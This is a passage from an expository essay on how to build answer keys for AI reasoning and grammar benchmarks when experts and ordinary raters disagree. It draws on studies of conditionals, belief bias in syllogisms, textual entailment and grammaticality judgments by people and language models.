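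A problem about taxis went the other way. In a certain city 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness gets the color right 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue? The textbook answer uses Bayes' rule, which combines the witness's reliability with the share of blue cabs:

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

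Students who relied mainly on the witness, and so answered above 70%, scored higher on cognitive ability than those who answered near 41%. Explaining the textbook solution didn't move people strongly toward it either. Some philosophers and psychologists had long argued that the textbook solution misapplies the rule here, because the share of blue cabs in the whole city may be a poor guide to which cabs were on that street that night.

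Stanovich and West took results like these as a sign that the rule might be the wrong one for the problem. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, replied that there is little evidence that the principle can decide between rival rules, and that a person can understand a rule and still not accept it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results, people who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If acceptance came from understanding, we would expect the more reflective group to be the one that moved toward the rule. The correlation could have other explanations, but it makes movement toward a rule hard to treat as proof that the rule is right.

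It is safer to use such patterns to decide which items to take back to the experts. When thoughtful raters resist an answer even after a good explanation, the experts should see the raters' best argument and reply in writing, citing the rule they rely on and explaining why it covers this case. It is better to ask experts who didn't write the key, since they have less reason to defend it. But these experts can give in to pressure, so the same batch should include a few items where nobody doubts the key, each with the strongest available argument against the key's answer. If the experts withdraw those answers too, their withdrawals on the disputed items are only weak evidence that the key is wrong.

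### Sorting a hundred conflicts

Suppose a team's 1,000-item benchmark has 100 conflict items left after a check with fresh raters, which should have removed most of the slips. The team then runs the remaining tests and counts each item once, under the change that made its conflict disappear.

- 40 disappear when the raters learn the rule and the argument for it, with both sides argued. The expert answer stays in the key. If the model will be talking to people who don't know the rule either, a good answer should probably state it, because a bare verdict will look wrong to many of them.
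- 25 disappear when the team rewords the question. The old labels are answers to a question that the two panels read differently, so the team should throw them out and collect new ones from both panels.
- 15 disappear because the experts withdraw their answer. The team corrects the key, then rechecks other items that rest on the same rule or came from the same expert. Some of those may be wrong even though the ordinary raters agreed with them.
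- 20 remain. The raters understand the question and the rule, the experts stand by their answer, and the two groups still disagree.

The experts and the public at first seemed to disagree on 10% of the test, but only 2% of the test, or 20 items, reflects a difference in standards. Collecting more ratings won't resolve those items. Someone has to decide which group's standard the model should follow, and until then the team should keep both answers on file.

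## Scoring inferences: formal logic or what people conclude

Most of the difficulty in writing an answer key for logic comes from ordinary language. The rules of logic are exact, and logicians rarely disagree about how to apply them. But before anyone can apply the rule for "if" to a sentence, they have to decide whether the speaker was using "if" the way logicians do.

### Three readings of "if"

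Logicians' "if" is the material conditional. This table sets it beside two other readings:

| p | q | Material conditional | "Only if" reading | "Regardless" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | false |

Suppose "if p, then q" is true and p is false. The material conditional allows both of the bottom two rows, so q could be true or false, and the right answer to "is q true?" is "can't tell". Of those rows, the "only if" reading allows just the last, where q is false, so the answer is "no". The "regardless" reading allows just the third, where q is true, so the answer is "yes".

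People tend to interpret "if" as "only if" when the condition looks like something done in exchange for a reward. When Mary says that Paul will get $50 if he mows the lawn, listeners assume that he has to mow to get it. If he were going to get the money anyway, she would have had little reason to mention the lawn.

"If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" works differently, since people take it to mean that there is pizza whether or not the guest is hungry. The "if" part only indicates when the information would be useful. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin about biscuits on a sideboard. On most accounts, the listener still has to infer that the pizza is there regardless. The guest's hunger has no bearing on whether there is pizza, so the speaker must simply know that there is.

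### A key that marks the truth table wrong

Morosi and colleagues tested Mary's promise, others like it, and sentences like the one about the pizza, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The 313 people and 25 language models read the same short contexts, each followed by a conditional, and then said whether q was true. In two-thirds of the items, p was true and the context made clear whether q was true, so the expected answer didn't depend on how anyone read "if". In the rest, p was false, and the expected answer was "no" for sentences like the one about the lawn and "yes" for sentences like the one about the pizza.

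People gave the expected "no" on the lawn items over 88% of the time, but the expected "yes" on the pizza items only 57% of the time. The models showed this pattern much less, and most of them applied one reading to every item. Twelve, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, followed the truth table and lost points on both kinds of item. Another eight, including Llama 3.3, read every "if" as "only if", which gave the expected answer on the lawn items but not on the pizza items. Accuracy did not differ detectably between open and closed models, between architectures, or between models trained specifically for reasoning and the rest. Average accuracy was also nearly the same in all four languages.

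Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models handle literal meaning well but don't yet infer what speakers mean, which they call a decontextualization bias. That may fairly describe the eight models that read the pizza sentence as "only if", but the other twelve were just following the truth table.

A strict logical key would give "can't tell" as the answer for both the lawn and the pizza. The other two-thirds of the items would keep their answers. The table shows how this would affect scores on the items whose answers change.

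| | Lawn items, original key | Pizza items, original key | Lawn items, strict key | Pizza items, strict key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% | under 12% | at most 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 16.7% | at most 2.8% | at most 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 2.8% | at most 88.9% | at most 97.2% |

The strict scores are upper limits because an answer that missed the original key wasn't necessarily "can't tell". Llama 3.3's limit of 83.3% is almost certainly far too high. A model that treats every "if" as "only if" will answer that there is no pizza, which is wrong under either key. So although Llama 3.3 had the highest overall accuracy of the 25 models, it would drop to near zero on these items, while Gemini 2.5 Pro might get nearly all of them right. Most people would fail the lawn items.

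The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may answer differently. But the effect of changing the answer key doesn't depend on which models are tested.

### How human is the human key?

A large majority of participants agreed with the answer key on the lawn items, but only a small majority did on the pizza items. An earlier study of English speakers, which Morosi and colleagues built on, found nearly the same pattern (82% for "only if" and 58% for "regardless"), so the small majority probably wasn't an accident of this sample.

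The researchers had also chosen "yes" in advance, based on what linguistic theory predicts listeners will infer, and the listeners matched this pizza key a little more than half the time. A model that said "yes" as often as people do would score about 57%, while one that always said "yes" would score 100% even though hardly anyone answers that way. Falcon 7-B, a small model that tended to say "yes" whatever the question, got 47.2% of the pizza items right, nearly three times Llama 3.3's score. Its higher score presumably doesn't reflect better reasoning about what speakers mean.

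Collecting the answer key from a panel wouldn't have helped much. About 26 people per language answered each pizza item. If 57% of a population would say "yes", a random panel of 25 will have a majority against "yes" about a quarter of the time. The average could also hide large differences between items. One item, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", sounds less like an offer than the version with "you", and some people may have been unsure how to interpret it.

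The "human" standard also comes from a restricted group. The researchers excluded people with speech or language disorders, people who identified as neurodivergent, and those who got too many filler questions wrong. These are common precautions in language research, but anyone who presents a benchmark as a measure of human-like reasoning should report them next to the score.

Another problem is that the researchers sorted people's typed replies into true, false and undetermined but, by their own description, sorted the models' replies only into true and false. A model that kept to the truth table would often have answered "can't tell", which fits neither category.

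If every reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro really was coded true or false, then it answered on about 89% of the lawn items that Paul and others like him had been paid, and on about 97% of the pizza items that the pizza was not there. No reading of "if" produces that combination. More likely, Gemini kept answering "can't tell" and the researchers counted this as wrong on both kinds of item. In that case the scores are consistent with the key, but the description of the coding is incomplete. Anyone who wants to reuse the benchmark can check this in the results the researchers have posted online.

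The wording of the question may have made the readings harder to tell apart. It asked whether, "based on what Mary says", it was true that Paul got the money. Someone who thinks Mary's words leave the matter open could answer "no", meaning that it doesn't follow from what she said. On the lawn items, that person would get a point for an inference they had refused to make, unless they typed enough for the coders to notice.

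It would be better to ask both "Does Mary's sentence settle whether Paul got the money?", which tests logic, and "Do you think he got it?", which tests what a listener would conclude. Answering "no" to both is consistent, and most people might do so. The models that followed the truth table might too, in which case much of their apparent difference from people would disappear.

### One inference, two opposite keys

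*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reasoning about what people must do and may do. One item went roughly like this: if you want to drive a car, you must have a license; you don't want to drive a car; so you don't have to have a license. Like the expected answer about the lawn, this goes from "not p" to "not q". Logicians call this denying the antecedent and count it as a fallacy, and the benchmark scores it as one.

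Llama 3.3 accepted the inference about the license and lost the point. Accepting the same kind of inference had earned it 97.2% on the lawn items. GPT-4o rejected the inference and got the point, though it had lost points in the other study for following the truth table. Ozeki and colleagues did ask whether the conclusion "follows from" the premises, which comes closer to telling the model that logic is the standard. Still, a developer who trained a model on both answer keys without that context would reward it for opposite answers.

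Ozeki and colleagues didn't follow formal logic in every case either. In the standard logic of obligation, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox. The conclusion sounds absurd to an ordinary listener because it suggests that burning the letter would satisfy the obligation, and the benchmark counts the inference as invalid. Conversely, most people think that "you may eat an apple or a banana" implies "you may eat an apple". The standard logic doesn't allow that step, but the benchmark counts it as valid.

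By a count of the problem types, this part of the benchmark marks the intuitive answer correct in 160 of its 640 problems, even though the logic gives the opposite answer. This choice is easier to defend because specialists have long treated these cases as problems for the standard theory, so many of them would side with the ordinary listener against the codified rule.

But the question doesn't indicate when the standard has changed. Without solved examples, GPT-4o matched the key on 40% of the Ross problems and Llama 3.3 on 10%. With one solved example of each type in the prompt, both reached 100%. Ozeki and colleagues suspect that gains like these may come from matching surface patterns. Even if so, the low scores don't show that the models were unable to give the intuitive answer, because they may have been following the other standard.

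One group of errors on the benchmark probably comes from its wording. The answer key counts "you can choose to follow the rules of the game" as a valid conclusion from "you must follow the rules of the game", because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. All five models rejected it. Many people would too, since "can choose to" usually implies that you may also choose not to. "You are allowed to follow the rules" would test the same principle with less risk of misunderstanding.

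### Believable conclusions and valid arguments

An argument is valid only if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines" is invalid, though its conclusion is true and people can easily mistake it for a good argument. Replacing "canines" with "lizards" keeps the form the same and the premises true but makes the conclusion false: "No dogs are cats. No lizards are cats. Therefore, some dogs are lizards."

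Psychologists call the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions belief bias. It is one of several content effects, in which the subject matter of a problem changes how people judge its logic. Language models have them too. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), half with true conclusions and half with false ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, one of their ten models, judged validity correctly.

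| Argument | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |

The researchers measure the content effect as the average of two drops in accuracy, one on valid arguments with false conclusions and the other on invalid arguments with true conclusions. For immediate answers, the effect was (39.1 + 30.5)/2, or about 35 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to about 10 points. In a newer model, Qwen3-14B, it reduced the effect from 21 points to 1.

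Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the arguments the model judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. The difference is a direction that stands for "valid". They found a direction for "true" the same way, using the model's judgments of single statements.

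The directions for "valid" and "true" overlapped considerably, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models examined most closely (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The "valid" direction overlapped little with the directions for two other concepts, so the overlap with "true" wasn't just a side effect of using yes-or-no questions. Pushing the model's numbers along the "true" direction while it was judging an argument could also change whether it called the argument valid. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the two directions overlapped more.

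The reason for the overlap is less clear. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so the text has few examples that separate validity from truth. They didn't test this, but if it's right, a model could pick up the bias before anyone has written an answer key.

In Qwen2.5-32B, a correction that separated judging validity from judging truth reduced the content effect bias from 35 points to 7, but raised overall accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly. A benchmark that reports only total accuracy would show almost none of this change.

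### Why the lay answer has defenders for "if" but not for syllogisms

People depart from the logician's answer both when they conclude that Paul didn't get the money and when they call the argument about dogs and canines valid. Many linguists would defend the first departure, but hardly anyone defends the second.

The number of people who give an answer can't explain this. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a card problem. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king while John has the queen and someone else has the jack. But in data the paper cites, 60% of people said that it did. That is slightly more support than the "regardless" reading got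 for the pizza items, so an answer key built on majority votes would contain this fallacy too.

It matters more whether the answer reflects something the speaker meant. A listener who hears "only if" has probably understood Mary correctly, and she would probably confirm it if asked. In the card problem, by contrast, no hidden meaning of "or" makes the conclusion follow. According to the theory that Richardson and colleagues use, people hear that Sally has a king, match it to the half of the first sentence that mentions a king, and drop the other half too early. The theory also predicts that people would revise their judgment and give up this answer if further questions brought the dropped possibility back.

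The way an answer changes can also reveal an error. Richardson and colleagues gave 38 models 383 problems designed to tempt people into fallacies, and found that reversing the order of the premises led many of the models to commit fewer fallacies. The order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them. The reading of "if" also changes between the lawn and pizza examples, but there the change of subject is good evidence that the speaker means something different.

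The lay answer to the syllogism makes sense as an answer to a different question, whether to believe that some dogs are canines. People should believe that however good or bad the argument is. But the question in the item is whether the argument supports the conclusion. If arguments counted as valid only when people already believed their conclusions, no valid argument could change anyone's mind.

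A key for syllogisms should therefore follow logic. Ordinary raters are a poor source for it, because a majority vote can't remove a bias that most of them share. Using stronger models won't necessarily fix this. In Richardson and colleagues' data, models that ranked higher on a popular leaderboard were no more accurate on these problems, and a larger share of their errors were ones the theory predicts people will make. The correlation was modest (0.36), and the problems were chosen to be tempting, so the result is little evidence about reasoning in general. But it does mean that when a strong model makes a human-like error, this is only weak evidence that its answer is a legitimate reading of the problem.

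An answer key based on formal logic still depends on whether categories can be empty. Bertolazzi and colleagues assume, as traditional logic does, that every category has at least one member, so they count this argument as valid: "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." In modern logic, "all canines are cats" means that if anything is a canine, it is a cat, which is true when there are no canines. The premises could then be true and the conclusion false. This is another case of a material conditional with a false "if" part, but here logicians disagree with each other. The key needs to state which convention it uses.

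### The dispute over textual entailment

Language researchers argued about this twenty years ago, when they began building large tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Under linguists' strict definition, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every possible situation where A is true. Poliak (2020) recounts in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that the first of a series of public challenges used a looser definition. Under its guidelines, annotators were to accept an inference that was very probable, even if it wasn't certain.

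In 2005 the linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected that the examples mixed what a sentence entails with what its speaker merely suggests and what the reader happens to know about the world. They wanted labels based on linguistic theory. They argued that a computer program can't be expected to know everything about the world, but that it can't be said to understand language unless it can handle the inferences a text supports. If a test mixes the two, a wrong answer could mean that the program can't interpret the word "or", or only that it lacks information about Wimbledon.

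Christopher Manning (2006), a computer scientist and linguist, took the other side in *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk at Stanford. He described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense is needed. He wanted programs that match texts by meaning more accurately than a keyword search does, and people who search for information rarely care whether an inference comes from grammar or background knowledge.

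The second challenge, in 2006, adopted a definition close to Manning's view. Under this definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would typically conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". In one example from the guidelines, a man has an office in Century City. Annotators were to accept the inference that he works there, because it is so unlikely that he never goes to his office and works somewhere else. They could also assume common knowledge, such as that a country's president is one of its citizens.

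Even this definition, which accepts what readers infer from a text, excludes conclusions that rest on belief bias. In an example from the third challenge, the text says that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. Many readers know this is true, but the label is "not entailed" because the text gives no reason to think so.

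The most widely used later datasets went further toward ordinary judgment. For SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2017), crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote new ones that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Other crowdworkers then checked the labels of the development and test items, and the majority decided. Poliak gives examples that a strict key would label differently (the second is paraphrased):

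| Text | Hypothesis | Crowd's label | Strict logical label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog | A woman is sleeping | contradiction | neither (it could be another woman) |
| According to tax records, Waters made around $65,000 in 2000 | The records clearly show that Waters made "a lovely $65k" that year | entailment | neither ("around" has gone, and "clearly" and "lovely" are new) |

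Scale probably influenced the outcome as much as the arguments did. FraCaS, a test that linguists wrote by hand in the 1990s, has only about 350 examples, far too few to train a neural network, while the crowdsourced datasets have hundreds of thousands. But those datasets still use the technical label "entailment", so readers can easily mistake a score on them for a measure of logical ability. A model that applied the strict definition perfectly would lose points on both examples in the table.

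Under the 2006 definition, the lawn inference probably counts as an entailment, since people made it more than 88% of the time. The pizza inference has no clear label, because readers split 57 to 43 and so had no typical response. The early challenges sensibly told annotators to avoid vague examples where the inference had some probability but not clearly a very high one. Following that policy would mean leaving the pizza items out of the score, or at least reporting them separately.

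Something like the approach Zaenen and colleagues wanted has since returned in smaller tests. Poliak describes datasets that each target one kind of inference, such as negation, quantity or what a speaker implies, and others whose annotators marked whether an example depends on logic, word meaning or common sense. Test designers could do the same for "if" with little extra work, by giving each item one label for what the words entail and another for what a listener would conclude. The lawn item would be labeled "can't tell" for the first and "no" for the second, and a developer could see whether a model can give both answers or only one.

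## Scoring grammar: linguists' labels or speakers' judgments

A linguist's rule of grammar describes what speakers accept, so widespread disagreement from ordinary raters is evidence that the expert label is wrong. For example, one rule puts "perhaps" before "still", which makes "Gary still perhaps drives to work" ungrammatical. If native speakers find that sentence fine, that is evidence against the rule. Their disagreement wouldn't be evidence against an expert label on whether a syllogism is valid.

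Linguists reply that speakers' judgments are imperfect evidence, because people also misread sentences and run out of memory. In "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later", the athlete has no verb (a complete version would have "won" after "hired"). A reader may accept the sentence because they didn't notice the missing verb, which doesn't show that English allows it. Conversely, "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" has a verb for every animal, and many linguists call it grammatical, though hardly anyone can follow it. Linguists therefore distinguish grammaticality, whether a sentence obeys the rules of the language, from acceptability, how good it sounds, which also depends on factors such as memory and style.

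The distinction is reasonable, but it gives linguists an excuse to dismiss speakers' judgments whenever speakers reject a label. An answer key for grammar therefore needs a way to tell processing errors from variants, which are forms that some speakers' grammars allow and others' don't.

### Eighty sentences, three models and eighty people

An exchange in the journal *PNAS* centered on this problem. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, repeating each question ten times. The sentences covered eight constructions, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical examples of each.

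The models, from late 2022 and early 2023, matched the labels only 56 to 59% of the time, answered "yes" to about 75% of the questions, and often changed their answers when the same sentence was repeated. Eighty native speakers answered more consistently and were much better at spotting the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models didn't have a human-like command of grammar.

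Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, went back to the human answers and found that people often departed from the labels too:

- On nested clauses, like the sentence about the trophy, people matched the labels 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.
- They accepted adverb orders like "still perhaps" 43% of the time, though the key counted these as wrong.
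- On sentences that used "themselves" for one person, one group of participants followed the labels and another accepted every sentence.

Dentella and colleagues had mostly attributed people's departures from the answer key to factors such as tiredness and distraction. Hu and colleagues thought real differences between speakers explained the departures better, since singular "themselves" may be good English for the people who accepted it.

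The evidence for this comes from very few people. Each participant judged only one construction, so ten people judged the adverbs and another ten judged "themselves". The 43% must be a share of answers, because 43% of ten people isn't a whole number. Ten people are enough to show that speakers don't all share the key's standard, but far too few to show what share of English speakers hold each view.

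Hu and colleagues also noticed that the two groups had done slightly different tasks. People had to press one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models could answer freely and the researchers coded the replies. When the models got the same instructions as the people, the two oldest stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the linguists' labels more often than people did. That doesn't necessarily mean they were better at judging English, because if the labels are wrong about singular "themselves", a model can gain points by rejecting sentences that are fine.

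In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected to the scoring. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues had counted the stray "C" as the answer "correct". Leivada and colleagues doubted that anyone would give a person credit for that. The 2023 study's sentences were also online, so the newer models might have seen them in training.

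The reply didn't address the adverbs or "themselves". But the original study had conceded that speakers vary a little, and gave an example from its own answer key, which labeled a sentence containing "the child who the lawnmower had startled" grammatical. A participant who had been taught in school to use "whom" there could reject the sentence and be marked wrong.

### Telling an error from a variant

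Dentella and colleagues used the linguists' labels as the standard and showed people the same sentence ten times. People's answers became steadier and moved toward the labels, as we would expect if the early departures were errors. Hu and colleagues compared people with each other. If everyone had the same grammar and sometimes slipped, the slips should be scattered, but the answers about the word "themselves" came from two distinct groups.

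Combining the two approaches works better than using either alone. Someone who accepts singular "themselves" ten times out of ten probably isn't slipping, but consistency isn't proof, since a reader could also miss the athlete's missing verb every time. Asking "What did the athlete do?" would reveal the omission, and most people would then presumably agree that the sentence was wrong. No similar question would make a speaker who uses singular "themselves" consider it a mistake.

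| Check | If it was an error | If it is a variant |
|---|---|---|
| The same person judges the sentence again, with more time | The answer tends to change | The answer stays the same |
| Someone points out the supposed problem | The person agrees that the sentence is broken | The person still finds it fine |
| Researchers compare many people | Departures are scattered, or most common in sentences that are hard to read | People fall into groups, perhaps by age or region |
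| Researchers look at what people say and write | People rarely produce the form, and correct it when they notice | Some people use it regularly |

By these checks, the trophy sentence looks like an error and singular "themselves" looks like a variant. The adverbs could be either. An acceptance rate of 43% could come from ten people who each waver, or from four who always accept and six who almost never do. Telling these cases apart requires each person's individual answers.

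The second check needs care because speakers may defer to anyone who sounds like a teacher. Dentella and colleagues note that researchers often tell participants to judge by how they use the language and to ignore what counts as correct. But they asked their own participants only whether each sentence was "grammatically correct in English", which some people will take to be about school rules. Researchers who want an answer key that describes speech should ask something closer to "Could you imagine saying this?"

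The linguist's label can stay when the checks point to an error, even if most raters miss it. If the checks point to a variant, a single yes-or-no label will mark some speakers' ordinary English as wrong, so it's better to record who accepts the form or leave the item out of the score.

### Judging one sentence or comparing two

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure a model's grammatical knowledge. Hu and colleagues argued that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests its understanding of the word "grammatical". They instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature being tested, and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. By this measure, even the older models were nearly perfect on everything except nested clauses.

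Leivada and colleagues replied that people can judge a sentence without seeing it paired with another, and that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. If a model's probabilities reflected grammar, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoffs they found sorted only 58 to 60% of the sentences correctly.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why there is no such cutoff. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express that message, as well as on whether they express it grammatically. Suppose a message has probability P(m), a speaker makes an error with small probability ε, and there are K possible errors. Then, roughly,

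P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(same message with one particular error) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels out, so comparing the two sentences isolates the effect of grammar. If ε is 0.01 and K is 100, the grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. But one message can be a million times as common as another, and then an ungrammatical version of the common message is still 100 times as probable as a grammatical version of the rare one. GPT-2, for example, assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

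In their tests, two models picked the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. This answers the argument about cutoffs, but the method still needs two sentences, while people can judge one. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also argues against using probabilities. Its test sentences range from the merely odd to the scrambled, such as "John was craving a of glass water cold".

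Two studies from 2026 looked inside the models for a standard for judging single sentences. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took ordinary sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the model's internal numbers. On grammar tests written by people, the classifier separated good sentences from bad ones better than the model's probabilities did. It was worse than the probabilities at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it was detecting something closer to grammar than to common sense.

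In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used linguists' examples from journal articles and a syntax textbook to build a similar classifier for each of 25 models. They tested the classifiers on 67 other sets of sentences, each covering one point of grammar. The classifiers worked on 94% of the sets in the best model and 13% in the smallest. Li and Kim also built classifiers from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points at most, so the classifiers weren't just detecting probability, though they picked up some general acceptability along with the grammar.

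These models therefore seem to encode something like the linguists' distinction for single sentences, but they may not use it when they answer questions. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children speak long before they can make explicit judgments about grammar. A grammar checker relies on the model's answers, so someone building one should grade how the model answers questions about single sentences.

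### How often speakers overrule linguists

Linguists have traditionally labeled sentences by consulting their own intuitions and perhaps those of a few colleagues. In the early 2010s, Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko, who study how people process language, argued that this practice relies on too few people and too few sentences, and that the judges often know which answer would support their theory.

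Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida responded by testing linguists' examples on ordinary speakers. In 2012 they tested the examples in David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, and about 98% of the judgments held up. A year later, with Carson Schütze, they tested a random sample from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) reports that this second study covered 148 contrasts, such as "It seems to him that Kim solved the problem" against "He seems to that Kim solved the problem". Each contrast had eight sentences of each kind, and 936 native speakers took part.

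The speakers agreed with the linguists on 95% of the contrasts. Qiu and colleagues reanalyzed the answers with newer software and got 91%, or 135 of the 148. Few of the other 13 were real conflicts:

- In nine, speakers leaned the linguists' way, but too weakly to rule out chance.
- In two, they leaned slightly the other way.
- In two, they clearly preferred the sentence that the linguists had marked as worse.

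With other tasks and statistical tests, the number of clear reversals ranged from zero to three. True conflicts about published judgments are therefore rare, about 2% at most. Gibson and Fedorenko's criticism still partly holds, because a low error rate doesn't show which labels are wrong. A benchmark that tested those two contrasts would penalize models for agreeing with almost everyone else.

The high agreement also applies to comparisons between sentences, while a yes-or-no key requires a verdict on each sentence separately. Linguists marked "Ginny remembered to have bought the beer" as only marginally grammatical next to "Ginny remembered to bring the beer". Speakers could prefer the second sentence and still accept both. A key that recorded the linguists' "marginal" as "ungrammatical" could therefore conflict with speakers' judgments, even though the study had found agreement.

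This helps explain why Dentella and colleagues' 80 sentences produced so much more disagreement. They asked for a judgment on each sentence and deliberately included some less familiar constructions, such as the adverb orders. The nested clauses they used also strain memory in a way most published examples don't.

### Whether ChatGPT resembled linguists or laypeople

Qiu and colleagues gave the sentences from the *Linguistic Inquiry* study to the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT did three tasks that people had already done: rating each sentence relative to a reference sentence, rating it on a seven-point scale, and choosing the better sentence of a pair. They ran every item 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The ranges in the table come from different statistical tests.

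| Task | ChatGPT's correlation with laypeople | ChatGPT's agreement with linguists | Laypeople's agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference | 0.69 | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| Seven-point scale | 0.72 | 75–95% | 87–93% |
| Choosing from a pair | 0.39 | 88–89% | 91–94% |

ChatGPT's ratings were most like laypeople's on the seven-point scale, where the averages didn't differ detectably. When it rated sentences against a reference, it gave grammatical sentences lower scores than people did and ungrammatical ones higher scores.

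Given pairs of sentences, ChatGPT chose the one linguists preferred 88% of the time and people did so 89% of the time, but they often disagreed with the linguists on different pairs. For example, ChatGPT almost always preferred "Who asked who the hell out?" to "Who the hell asked who out?", while over 90% of people chose the second. These differences show up in the correlation of 0.39 but not in the similar totals.

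The study can't really show whether ChatGPT's judgments were closer to the linguists' or the speakers', because the two groups hardly ever disagreed. In examples like "who the hell", ChatGPT differed from both, so its answer was wrong by either standard. To find out which group a model matches better, researchers would need a set of sentences on which the two groups disagree, and the *Linguistic Inquiry* sample had only about two.

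The instructions may also have pushed ChatGPT toward the experts' judgments, since they asked it to "serve as a linguist". And 50 runs of one model probably vary less than 50 speakers do, so a small quirk of the model can look like a firm judgment. This may partly explain why ChatGPT clearly reversed the linguists' judgments on up to 10 of the 148 contrasts, compared with at most three for people.

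Results in English may not carry over to other languages. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 scored between 83% and 100% on three English constructions. The paper reports Norwegian results for two of these, on which GPT-4 scored 78% and 29%.

### When an authority sets the rule

Some grammar benchmarks instead use the rules of prescriptive authorities, such as national language academies. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested models on 30 languages, with 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences in each. A sentence counted as incorrect only if the error was indisputable according to the language's authorities. The linguists who wrote the sentences had to leave out contested usages and forms that the authorities had come to accept.

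These are enacted rules, like a publisher's house style, so speakers' disagreement doesn't count against them in the same way. The standard Finnish for "to Thailand" is "Thaimaahan", and "Thaimaaseen" remains nonstandard, however many people say it, until the authority changes the rule.

Even recent models do badly on this test. The best of the 53 scored 0.36 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, that means at most 68% right answers. The scores are low partly by design, because a sentence could be included only if at least two of five models misjudged it, and the final set favored sentences that the most models misjudged. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would go wrong on ordinary text.

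The models tended to err by accepting sentences that the answer key marks as wrong. They may have failed to learn the rules, or they may have learned how native speakers use the language. Burkert and colleagues told the linguists to look for common mistakes, including those of native speakers, and they suggest that models learn to accept errors that are common in their training text. The English set tests whether a model accepts only "were" in sentences like "If I were rich". Many native speakers say "was", so a model that accepts it matches their usage but is marked wrong.

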